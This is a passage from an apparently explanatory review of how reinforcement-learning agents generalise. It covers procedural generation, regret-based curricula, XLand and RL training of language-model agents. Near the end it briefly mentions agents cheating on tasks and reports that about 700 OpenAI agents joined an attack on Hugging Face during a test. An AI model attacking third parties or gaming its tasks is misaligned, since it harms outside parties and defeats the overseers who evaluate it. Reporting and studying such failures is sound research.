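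In every building, the best possible return is 1 from either room. An algorithm that averages these best returns over the buildings would therefore rate left and right equally. But no single door on the left works in every building, so going left is worth only 0.5. The policy of going right is optimal from the start in every building, as Weak Proximity requires. Strong Proximity excludes this family, because no policy is optimal from the left room in every building.

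Under Strong Proximity, averaging the best returns works, because the same policy can achieve all of them. Malik and colleagues give an algorithm that does this one step at a time. At each step it samples

n = (H²/ε²) log(2H|A|/δ)

environments, averages the best return available after each action, and keeps the action with the highest average. If all the environments share the same deterministic transitions, the resulting policy is within ε + 3αH + 3βH of the best average return with probability at least 1 − δ, where β is the error in estimating the best returns. The number of queries is polynomial, and the rewards can differ by any amount between environments.

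In practice, this could still be many environments. For H = 20, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n is about 295,000 per step. The shared policy also has to be almost perfect, since α = 0.01 already allows a loss of 0.6 out of a maximum return of 1. Malik and colleagues call this a toy setting, and it excludes randomly slipping wheels and buildings with different layouts.

### What memory, adaptation and context can repair

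Many of these hard cases assume that the robot must choose a policy without finding out which environment it is in. If there are two doors and the robot gets a second attempt, it can remember which door was wrong and choose the other. Memory doesn't help if the robot gets only one attempt, or if the wrong door opens onto a lift shaft.

Adaptation at test time also helps in the building with decoy routes. The robot doesn't need the hidden route if it can search the new building for a decoy, which takes only a polynomial number of queries. But Malik and colleagues prove that training can't make this search substantially faster unless it uses an exponential number of queries. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar finding from earlier work. For some families of environments, a method must practise in each one to find its best policy, but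 a little practice is enough.

Knowing the context can remove the need to search. If the robot knew which numbered decoy was active, and had learned the numbering, it could go straight there in any wing except the one with the hidden route. When the context is hidden, the agent may be able to infer it. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the agent infers it from its past interactions. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) uses a short exploratory run to estimate features such as friction or wind. Neither method needs further training in the new environment, but both require the context to have a detectable effect on the agent's observations.

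A known context is especially useful when small changes in it have small, predictable effects. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, use this to train in one context, c₀, for others nearby. Their starting point is the Bellman equation, on which TD learning is based, written here for a context c:

Q(s, a, c) = E[ R_c + γQ(s′, a′, c) ].

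Their context-enhanced Bellman equation replaces the reward and transitions in context c with linear approximations around c₀. When transitions are deterministic, the next state becomes

s′(c) ≈ s′(c₀) + (∂s′/∂c)(c − c₀).

For example, a robot that brakes from two metres a second on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 stops after about 41 cm. The linear approximation underestimates the stopping distance by about 0.5 cm at a coefficient of 0.45 and by 2 cm at 0.4, so doubling the change in friction roughly quadruples the error. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, the approximation underestimates the distance by 131 cm.

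Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in Q also grows at most with the square of the distance from c₀, if the rewards, transitions and policy are smooth enough and the discount factor γ is small enough. If a change in the state can produce an equally large change in both the next state and the policy's action, the theorem requires γ < 0.5, which means looking only about two steps ahead.

The training method takes recorded steps from c₀ and adjusts the next state and reward to approximately what they would have been in a nearby context. On a simulated pendulum, a running cheetah and a walking ant, training on the adjusted data usually gave better results than training in c₀ alone. It often did about as well as domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters and so trains in the nearby contexts themselves. It did worse than domain randomisation for some of the ant's target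 directions, and at the cheetah's highest target speeds, training in c₀ alone worked best.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound for Weak Proximity, because the decoy routes jump from place to place and so have no derivative. With smooth changes, the method needs one derivative per factor, so six factors require six derivatives rather than a million combinations, as long as the robot stays close to c₀. The agent also has to know the context and the derivatives, and the training method assumes deterministic transitions. These assumptions are more realistic in a simulator with known equations than in an unfamiliar building.

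## How many and how varied training environments must be

Engineers rarely know derivatives like these for an office building. The usual way to narrow the generalisation gap is to train in more environments. Researchers have used video games to measure how many are needed, because a generator can produce any number of levels.

### Counting levels in CoinRun

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a game called CoinRun to measure how well agents generalize. A character starts at the left end of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the right end without touching any obstacles. A numbered seed determines each level, so the researchers could train one agent on exactly 100 levels and another on 16,000.

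Every agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps, regardless of how many training levels it had, and then played new levels. The agents used either a small three-layer network or a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. Each setup was run five times with different levels. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
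|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 93 | 76 | 98 | 91 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved almost every training level but failed on a third of the new ones. The deeper network needed 4,000 training levels to bring the gap between its success rates on training and new levels below two percentage points, and the smaller one needed 16,000. The number of levels required therefore depends on the network as well as the game.

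The number of training levels an agent needs also varies between games and is hard to guess. In RandomMazes, the agent has to find the exit of a maze between 3 and 25 cells wide while seeing only the cells around it. The rules are simpler than CoinRun's, but the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 mazes and fell below two points only with 64,000. One likely reason is that the agent has to remember where it has been. The RandomMazes agents also used a network with memory, so the comparison with CoinRun is rough.

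A third game, CoinRun-Platforms, has larger levels with several coins. After two billion steps of training on 6,400 levels, agents scored 11.7 on those levels and 11.4 on new ones, so the gap had almost closed. Agents trained on unlimited levels scored 15.9 on new ones, which shows that more levels can still help after the gap has almost closed. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a post that accompanied the study, lists the relationship between environment complexity and the number of levels needed as a question for future work.

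### Sixteen games

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to the sixteen Procgen games, training each agent for 200 million steps on 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. According to OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), agents needed 500 to 1,000 levels in every game before they could generalise to new ones at all. By that standard, 200 office buildings would be too few, although a robot may learn more or less from a building than an agent learns from a game level.

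Training on a fixed sequence of levels worked much worse. The agent always started on the first level, moved to the next when it succeeded and returned to the first when it failed. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over. Many older benchmarks, including the Atari games, similarly train and test agents on nearly identical situations.

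Versions of the deeper network that were two and four times as wide, with roughly four and sixteen times as many parameters, learned faster and did better on new levels, so the extra capacity did not just go into memorising. The small network from the CoinRun study almost completely failed to train on the full variety of levels.

In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels, whereas in supervised learning more data usually makes the training set harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the easy levels act as a curriculum for the hard ones. For example, a random walk soon finds the cheese in a 3×3 maze but hardly ever in a 25×25 maze, and an agent that has learned to follow corridors in small mazes has a better chance in large ones.

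In each of eight games, PPO trained on only one level, chosen because random play would almost never find a reward there. After 200 million steps, its average return was zero in all eight games. Most single levels would be easier than these, but the result shows that a varied set of levels can be easier to learn from than one of its members, because variety can make exploration easier.

### What a small gap means

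A gap can also be small because the agent plays badly everywhere, as Cobbe and colleagues point out about some of their own results. Keshari therefore argues that researchers should always report the score of random play on the same levels. He ran PPO six times on each of eight Procgen games, training each run for 8 million steps on 200 levels. The table shows his results for four of the games, with actions sampled from the policy.

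| Game | Random play, new levels | Agent, new levels | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | −0.23 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 1.55 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 1.54 |

Miner and Heist have nearly the same gap, although only the Miner agent beat random play. In CoinRun the gap is close to zero because the agent solved only about 57% of levels of either kind. Random play is also a weak baseline. Cobbe and colleagues found that an agent trained without seeing the screen scores about 5 out of 10 in CoinRun, presumably by running right and jumping.

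The gap also depends on whether agents sample their actions or take the most probable one. In Heist, the gap was only 0.71 when agents took the most probable action, but they then scored below random play on both sets of levels. Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven of them tested agents on new levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents, nine without explicitly choosing to at test time. He does not claim that any published number is wrong.

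High entropy, meaning widely spread action probabilities, can be a misleading sign that an agent has not finished learning, though some researchers use it that way. By Keshari's thresholds, it would flag the agent in six of the eight games, but in four of those six the agent clearly beat random play. Part of the reason is that Procgen offers 15 actions, of which only 4 to 11 have different effects in a given game. Between 32% and 66% of the measured entropy came from probability spread over actions that did the same thing.

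These findings make it less reliable to rank games or methods by the gap alone, especially after short training. In Heist, for example, one network design had a gap about one point smaller than another's after 25 million steps, but both scored close to random play on new levels. The findings also make it harder to say how many training levels a game needs. With the same number of training levels, StarPilot's gap was about zero after 8 million steps and 2.1 after 25 million, though the longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game.

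The original curves for CoinRun and the mazes are more reliable, because agents there eventually solved at least 98% of the new levels. For Heist, however, Keshari reads the original Procgen curve for easy levels as ending at a score near 2, no better than random play. His own agents were weak, averaging 0.19 on new levels on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible score, so his results apply mainly to studies with small budgets.

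### Choosing levels by regret

Procedural generation, which builds new layouts from rules, is another common way to widen a training distribution besides domain randomisation. Both usually draw environments at random. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, objects that someone has to choose the distribution somewhat arbitrarily, and that useful environments become rarer as the range of possibilities grows. Suppose a robot struggles only when the floor is slippery, the ramp is steep and the parcel is heavy. If each condition holds independently in one building in ten, only one random building in a thousand gives the robot useful practice.

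Unsupervised environment design looks for the useful environments instead. For a level θ, many of these methods estimate the agent's regret,

Regret(π, θ) = V_θ(π*) − V_θ(π),

where V_θ(π) is the expected return of the agent's policy in that level, and π* is the best policy for it. Earlier sections used regret for the reward an agent loses while learning, but here it measures how much the present policy could still improve.

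| Building | Best possible return | Robot's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar floor plan | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Steep ramp to the customer | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| No way to reach the customer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who picked the building with the lowest return would choose the impossible one, whereas a designer who picked the one with the highest regret would choose the ramp. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that domain randomisation is the special case in which every level counts as equally useful.

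The best policy is usually unknown, so these methods have to estimate regret. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, which trains a second agent, the antagonist, on the same levels as the main agent. A level generator earns reward for levels where the antagonist does better than the main agent. The main agent did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained with domain randomisation. But in a car-racing game, Jiang found that PAIRED's generator often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

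A later method, ACCEL, builds up a store of levels:

1. It generates a random level, lets the agent play it without learning, and estimates the regret.
2. If the estimate is high enough, the level goes into the store.
3. The agent trains on stored levels. The algorithm favours those with high estimated regret and those it has not used for a while.
4. The algorithm makes small changes to these levels, such as adding a wall, estimates the regret again and stores the promising ones.

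Repeated edits turn simple levels into gradually harder ones. *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) explains that this approach relies on regret changing only gradually as a level changes. The decoy routes in the lower bound by Malik and colleagues would violate that assumption.

On Procgen, Jiang tested prioritised level replay, an earlier method that replays levels without editing them. It narrowed the gap significantly in 7 of the 16 games, and in 10 when combined with a method that alters the images during training. On the harder versions of the games, it raised scores on both training and new levels, so worse training did not cause the narrower gap there. Another curriculum method, TSCL, narrowed the gap in only two games and widened it in others, most of all in Dodgeball.

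How well such methods work depends on how they estimate regret. *TRACED* (2025) describes a common estimate, positive value loss, which is the average amount by which the agent's results exceed its value network's predictions. But results can also exceed a prediction because the prediction was poor or the agent was lucky. Levels can instead be scored by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves 95% of the time scores about 0.05, and one it always or never solves scores 0. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses learnability because earlier work found that positive value loss and another common estimate correlate poorly with it.

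*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that current estimates of regret miss challenging levels and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. Assigning credit to each wall is also difficult when the generator places them all before it gets any feedback. The paper's method gives the generator more frequent feedback and uses a new estimate of regret. The method's advantage over earlier ones grew with the size of the environment.

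### Billions of tasks

DeepMind tested much greater variety in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a combination of a landscape with objects, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The main agent trained on about 700,000 different games.

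Training on a fixed distribution of tasks did not succeed in XLand. The researchers instead kept changing the tasks in response to the agents' performance and trained several generations of agents, each of which started by imitating the one before. The final agent obtained some reward in every held-out evaluation task that people can solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. This breadth is impressive, but agents get reward at every step on which their goal is met, so an agent can obtain some reward by meeting its goal only briefly.

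The follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), added rules that the agent may have to discover, such as which two objects turn into a third when they touch. The Adaptive Agent gets several attempts at each task and remembers earlier attempts, but its network's parameters do not change during the test. It did better with more attempts on over 80% of the test tasks. It improved about as quickly as human players on 30 hand-designed tasks, though the players complained of lag. Most training episodes included repeated attempts at the same task, so training directly rewarded this behaviour, unlike the training of the robot that kept trying door A.

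In one experiment, agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher on new tasks than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, particularly on the tasks they found hardest. The larger of the two networks tested gained more from the larger pool. Each task combined a world with a game, so the 125-fold increase in tasks required only about 12 times as many worlds (50,000 rather than 4,000) and 10 times as many games (500,000 rather than 50,000).

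The agent does not need to see every combination. It took 100 billion steps in the main run, and each attempt lasts at least 75 steps, so it trained on at most about 5% of the 25 billion tasks. Learning one combination evidently helps it with others, as with the robot arm that learned from varied demonstrations.

The choice of tasks mattered here too. Agents trained on tasks sampled uniformly from the pool did far worse than agents whose curriculum filtered out tasks that were too easy or too hard, and a curriculum based on estimated regret did best. Larger networks also helped more when the tasks were more complex, though the researchers tested each agent on tasks as complex as those it trained on. They ran each of these comparisons only once because results had varied little between runs.

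Later methods choose more than the layout. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), for example, designs tasks and levels together as pairs.

### What variety costs

With a fixed training budget, an agent that trains on more levels gets less practice on each. In CoinRun, a budget of 256 million steps gives about 2.6 million steps per level when there are 100 levels. When levels are unlimited, the agent sees about two million of them, nearly all only once. Going from 100 levels to unlimited levels lowered the small network's success on training levels from 99% to 91% but raised its success on new levels from 67% to 90%. The deeper network's success on training levels fell by only about one percentage point.

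Adding randomness had a similar effect. Cobbe and colleagues replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones during training on 500 CoinRun levels. Learning slowed, so they doubled the training time, but success on new levels rose more than with standard methods against overfitting, such as penalising large weights.

The hundred billion steps of training in XLand amount to over a century of play at normal speed, even if each step is a single frame of the game. As with the Craftax run, that much practice is realistic only in a simulator.

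A policy trained for many environments can also perform worse in each of them. Biedenkapp notes that domain randomisation and procedural generation often have this effect, because an agent that does not know which environment it is in must choose actions that work well on average. Suppose a robot earns 6 for a slow delivery on any floor and 10 for a fast delivery on a dry floor, but loses 20 for a fast delivery on a wet floor. If half the floors are wet and the robot cannot tell which, it should always go slowly, and it earns 4 less on dry floors than a robot trained only on those. With a sensor for wet floors, it would earn 8 on average instead of 6.

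Choosing levels by regret can make this problem worse. If only 5% of real floors are wet, going fast earns 8.5 on average and is the better policy. But a fast robot has a regret of 26 on wet floors and none on dry ones, so the algorithm would keep selecting wet floors. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret goes slowly on about 87% of deliveries and earns only 6.3 on average. Avoiding falls may justify the lower average, but the designer should know about this tradeoff. Jiang calls the distortion curriculum-induced covariate shift and studies it on icy racing tracks.

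Variety also helps less when the tasks have little in common. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that training on some Atari games can help little with others, or even worsen performance on them. Its 20 survival tasks share the same physics, actions and reward to make transfer easier. Standard agents made progress on most of the tasks but remained far below human players, even though the researchers had switched off most of the possible variation in colours, shapes and sizes.

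Finally, an agent can overfit to the generator. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that generated levels can stop agents from memorising individual levels, but that agents may then rely on features the generated levels share. The Adaptive Agent failed a task that people could solve, in which it had to use one object to move another, because such situations were extremely rare in XLand. CoinRun always puts the coin at the right end of the level, so even unlimited levels cannot teach an agent whether to look for the coin or just run right. Later experiments that moved the coin confirmed this.

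## What pretrained language models change

An agent in CoinRun starts from a random network and has to learn everything from reward, including what an obstacle looks like. A language-model agent starts from a network already trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. Engineers then use reinforcement learning to make the agent better at tasks such as fixing software or planning a trip.

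### A better starting policy

Suppose a task requires one specific command of 20 tokens, and the model chooses among 100,000 tokens at each step. Random choices would produce the command once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts on average. If a pretrained model gives each correct token a probability of 0.8, it produces the command about once in 87 attempts. The task is the same, but its effective horizon is much shorter when training starts from the pretrained model.

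Even with a pretrained model, the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the output. If the model gives each required token a probability of 0.8, it would produce a particular sequence of 200 tokens about once in 2 × 10¹⁹ attempts. Real tasks usually have many acceptable solutions, which raises the chance of success, but a model can still start with a success rate too low to learn from.

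In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, in two simulated environments. In WebShop, an online shop, the model almost never succeeded at first, but 20 updates raised its success rate to 34.4%. In SciWorld, a laboratory with multi-stage experiments, success stayed near zero even after extensive training. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to imitate recorded attempts, including expert demonstrations. This raised its success rate in SciWorld to 18%, and reinforcement learning added another 20 percentage points.

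### How much a pass or fail can teach

Many of these tasks give a single reward at the end, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

| Pass rate | Information per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts all get the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 19% |
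| 1% | 0.08 bits | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 98% |

A pass is very informative when passes are rare. If only 1% of attempts pass, each pass carries 6.6 bits of information, but most attempts are failures, which carry about 0.014 bits each.

The last column matters because of how GRPO, a popular policy-gradient method for language models, works. It runs a group of attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward R with the rest of the group:

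advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If one attempt in 16 passes, its actions get an advantage of 3.9, and those in the failed attempts get −0.26. If all 16 fail because the task is too hard, or all 16 pass because it is too easy, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compares how much information models get from reinforcement learning and from pretraining. He estimates that each token of text provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. An attempt at a hard mathematics problem takes over 10,000 tokens, so a pass-or-fail reward provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. He guesses that long software tasks take a million tokens per attempt,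 which would mean that reinforcement learning on them provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

Ord points out that these figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and that partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He expects the inefficiency mainly to make models' gains narrower, so that they improve on the tasks companies train them on but gain fewer unplanned abilities than they did from pretraining.

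*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, argues that reinforcement learning provides few bits of information, but those bits are relevant to the task. Reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, which is practically impossible with pretraining. The post also argues that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives feedback on every token, because most of that feedback concerns details irrelevant to success.

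That last explanation seems incomplete. With rewards of 1 and 0, the simplest policy-gradient update is the same as imitating the successes in a fresh batch of attempts. If reinforcement learning does better, the advantage must come from something else, such as learning from failures or collecting new attempts more often.

The post partly agrees with Ord. It accepts that reinforcement learning can change a model only slightly and works only if the model starts with a reasonable pass rate. This is why developers increasingly use "mid-training", a stage of further pretraining on data that resembles the target tasks.

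Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results from OpenAI's models to estimate that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when the model is run. Epoch AI objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. Ord's estimate may describe the OpenAI models well, but it is a weak basis for predicting later ones.

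### Predictable training with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied scaling more systematically in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods, mainly on mathematics problems, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R on held-out problems:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1. The model reaches 40% at C_mid, 56% with ten times as much compute and 59.6% with a hundred times as much.

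Some changes to the method raised the level at which performance plateaued, while many others mainly affected how quickly the model approached that level. With ScaleRL, the researchers' preferred method, a curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half. Training from pass-or-fail rewards can therefore be quite predictable, even though each attempt provides little information.

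The held-out problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, so the curve doesn't predict performance in unfamiliar environments. A run may also level off because of the training method rather than the environment, as with the offline methods on long robot tasks.

### The same task in a harder environment

Mathematics problems also involve little interaction with an environment. For agents that use tools, *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between adding tasks under the same rules and changing the rules, such as which tools are available or what the agent observes. Many studies of harder tasks change the goal, so it is difficult to tell how much the environment contributes.

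In *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents*, Jing, Jiao and colleagues (2026) took 294 tasks from three benchmarks and kept their goals fixed while a language model added obstacles. The model did this in up to ten rounds, each building on the previous one. Automatic checks confirmed that an agent could still recover the necessary information.

In one task, the agent has to match customer, bank and invoice records and write a report on the discrepancies. In the original version, it can read three files directly. In the harder version, it first has to look up links, prepare exports, rebuild an index and deal with text encodings. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made three tool calls in the original version and scored 0.98 out of 1. In the harder version, it made 171 calls, ran out of turns while still gathering records, and scored 0.

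All six models did worse on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Success in original environments | Success in harder environments |
|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval-Live (office workflows) | 81–87% | 6–29% |
| Workspace-Bench-Lite (work with many files) | 59–70% | 45–51% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 81–91% | 39–47% |

Dependencies between the obstacles seem to have mattered most. On 15 of the Claw-Eval-Live tasks, DeepSeek failed every time in the harder environments but succeeded every time once the researchers removed the links that made one step depend on the result of another. In a separate test on the same 15 tasks, it succeeded on 93% when each round started from the original environment, but 7% when the rounds built on each other.

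The size of the drop is harder to interpret, partly because each model had only 50 turns per task. Averaged over the rounds of changes, about three quarters of DeepSeek's attempts on Claw-Eval-Live reached that limit, and some agents might have succeeded with more turns. The procedure also stopped adding obstacles to a task once DeepSeek had failed it three times, which helps explain why DeepSeek did worst on Claw-Eval-Live. But the other models' success rates there also fell, to between 13% and 29%, so this stopping rule can't explain the whole drop.

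Jing and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 8,428 of DeepSeek's recorded attempts from either the original or the harder environments, then tested them on the original benchmarks. The models trained on attempts from the harder environments did better in all nine comparisons, by 7 to 15 percentage points. Reinforcement learning in the harder environments might not have the same benefit, because these models imitated another model and didn't have to find a first success themselves.

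### Transfer between environments

Liu and colleagues studied which environments best prepare an agent for others. They fine-tuned the model, then trained it with reinforcement learning in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, SciWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and ALFWorld, a simulated household. They measured the richness of the states by the average number of characters in the agent's observations, and the difficulty of planning by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. The last column is calculated from their success rates.

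| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Average change in success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 points |

Training in any one environment lowered success in all the others, so "better transfer" here means a smaller loss. More realistic training environments did not seem to transfer better. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved more of the model's ability in SciWorld's laboratory tasks than training on ALFWorld's household tasks did, although the household tasks have more in common with the laboratory tasks than Sokoban does.

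Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. Attempts in ALFWorld were on average only two steps shorter than those in Sokoban, so the evidence for longer plans comes mostly from WebShop. The evidence for richer states is stronger because they also changed the states directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall or a web page on a monitor. This raised total success in the other environments by 6% to 33% in six comparisons, calculated from the published success rates. Liu and colleagues report a larger gain in three of the six.

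The added text changed success in the training environment by at most four points, whereas irrelevant dimensions lowered performance in *MDP Playground*. A pretrained language model can probably ignore a sentence about a wall more easily than the agents in *MDP Playground* could ignore irrelevant dimensions. Irrelevant detail can make a task harder to learn while also making the agent less likely to rely on features that exist only in the training environment.

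The demonstrations that made SciWorld learnable also helped the model keep its abilities in the environments they covered, but made it more likely to lose abilities in other environments, such as Sokoban. When a model first trained on the demonstrations was then trained in WebShop, its Sokoban success rate fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. Without the demonstrations, the rate went from 12.5% to 12.8%.

### The right difficulty and a reliable environment

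*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of difficulty in TravelPlanner, where an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary within a budget. The models almost always failed before training. After imitating 1,198 successful attempts, a three-billion-parameter model succeeded on 12.2% of the test tasks. The researchers then trained copies of it on 1,000 requests of different difficulty.

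| Training requests | Follows all common-sense rules | Meets all user requirements | Succeeds at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 79.7% | 46.9% | 45.3% |
| Medium | 69.2% | 49.0% | 41.1% |
| Hard | 48.4% | 47.2% | 25.9% |
| Mixed | 83.0% | 51.0% | 49.9% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result on hard requests to a lack of successful attempts. This fits how group-relative training works, since a group of attempts that all earn the same reward gives no learning signal. But the model trained on hard requests met the users' requirements about as often as the one trained on easy requests. Its main failure was in learning to produce consistent, factually grounded plans. The mixed set probably worked best because the model learned these basics from the easy requests.

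More training data was not always better. Doubling the mixed set to 2,000 requests raised success in TravelPlanner only from 49.9% to 50.8%, and it lowered average performance on unrelated question-answering tasks from 35.0% to 32.2%. More levels helped agents generalise in Procgen, but those levels varied the environment, while the requests added here all went to the same travel planner.

Wu and colleagues made tools fail with a fixed probability during training, then tested the model with working tools. Failure rates of up to 5% made little difference, but a 10% rate slowed learning and clearly lowered the final success rate. The demonstrations contained 9.2 tool calls on average. At that length, about 38% of attempts would include at least one failure at a 5% rate, and about 62% would at a 10% rate.

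Instead of choosing a fixed mixture, a training system can adjust the difficulty as the model improves. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, do this with problems generated from programming exercises. After each step, the difficulty d in an environment changes by

β(accuracy − target accuracy),

where β sets the speed of adjustment. If the model is right more often than the target, the problems get harder, and otherwise they get easier. The system sets an environment aside after five steps without a correct answer but may return to it later. This serves the same purpose as choosing levels by learnability.

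### Inconsistent errors

Agents that fail at complex tasks may do so in the same way every time or in a different way on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the difference by running a model many times on the same question and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. One of the versions tested uses squared distances.

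| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. The models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the attempts at each question by length, the longer ones were also considerably more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same.

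A model that is unsure how to solve a problem may both reason for longer and give less consistent answers, so the link between long reasoning and incoherence doesn't show that one causes the other. When models were given a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but Sonnet 4. This result fits uncertainty as the cause of incoherence better than it fits long reasoning.

In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, researchers trained networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they seem to have learned to aim for the minimum faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

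However, a high score can be misleading because it describes only the remaining errors. In the table, the best model, which is right 90% of the time, also has the most incoherent errors. A larger model can therefore become more "incoherent" simply by improving, even though it makes fewer random mistakes. This might explain some of the rise in incoherence with model size on hard questions, but not the pattern across questions, because accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning.

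Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited because they chose tasks with clear correct answers and, in their view, no meaningful error in the specified goal. They acknowledge that bias could dominate when the training objective is wrong. An agent with a consistent goal can also produce varied outcomes, for example by cheating in a different way each time. Some recent failures were also far from random. For example, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test.

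Averaging several independent answers divides the variance by the number of answers. This works for an exam question, but an agent that has already sent a payment can't average that action with other attempts.

### Longer tasks and reliability

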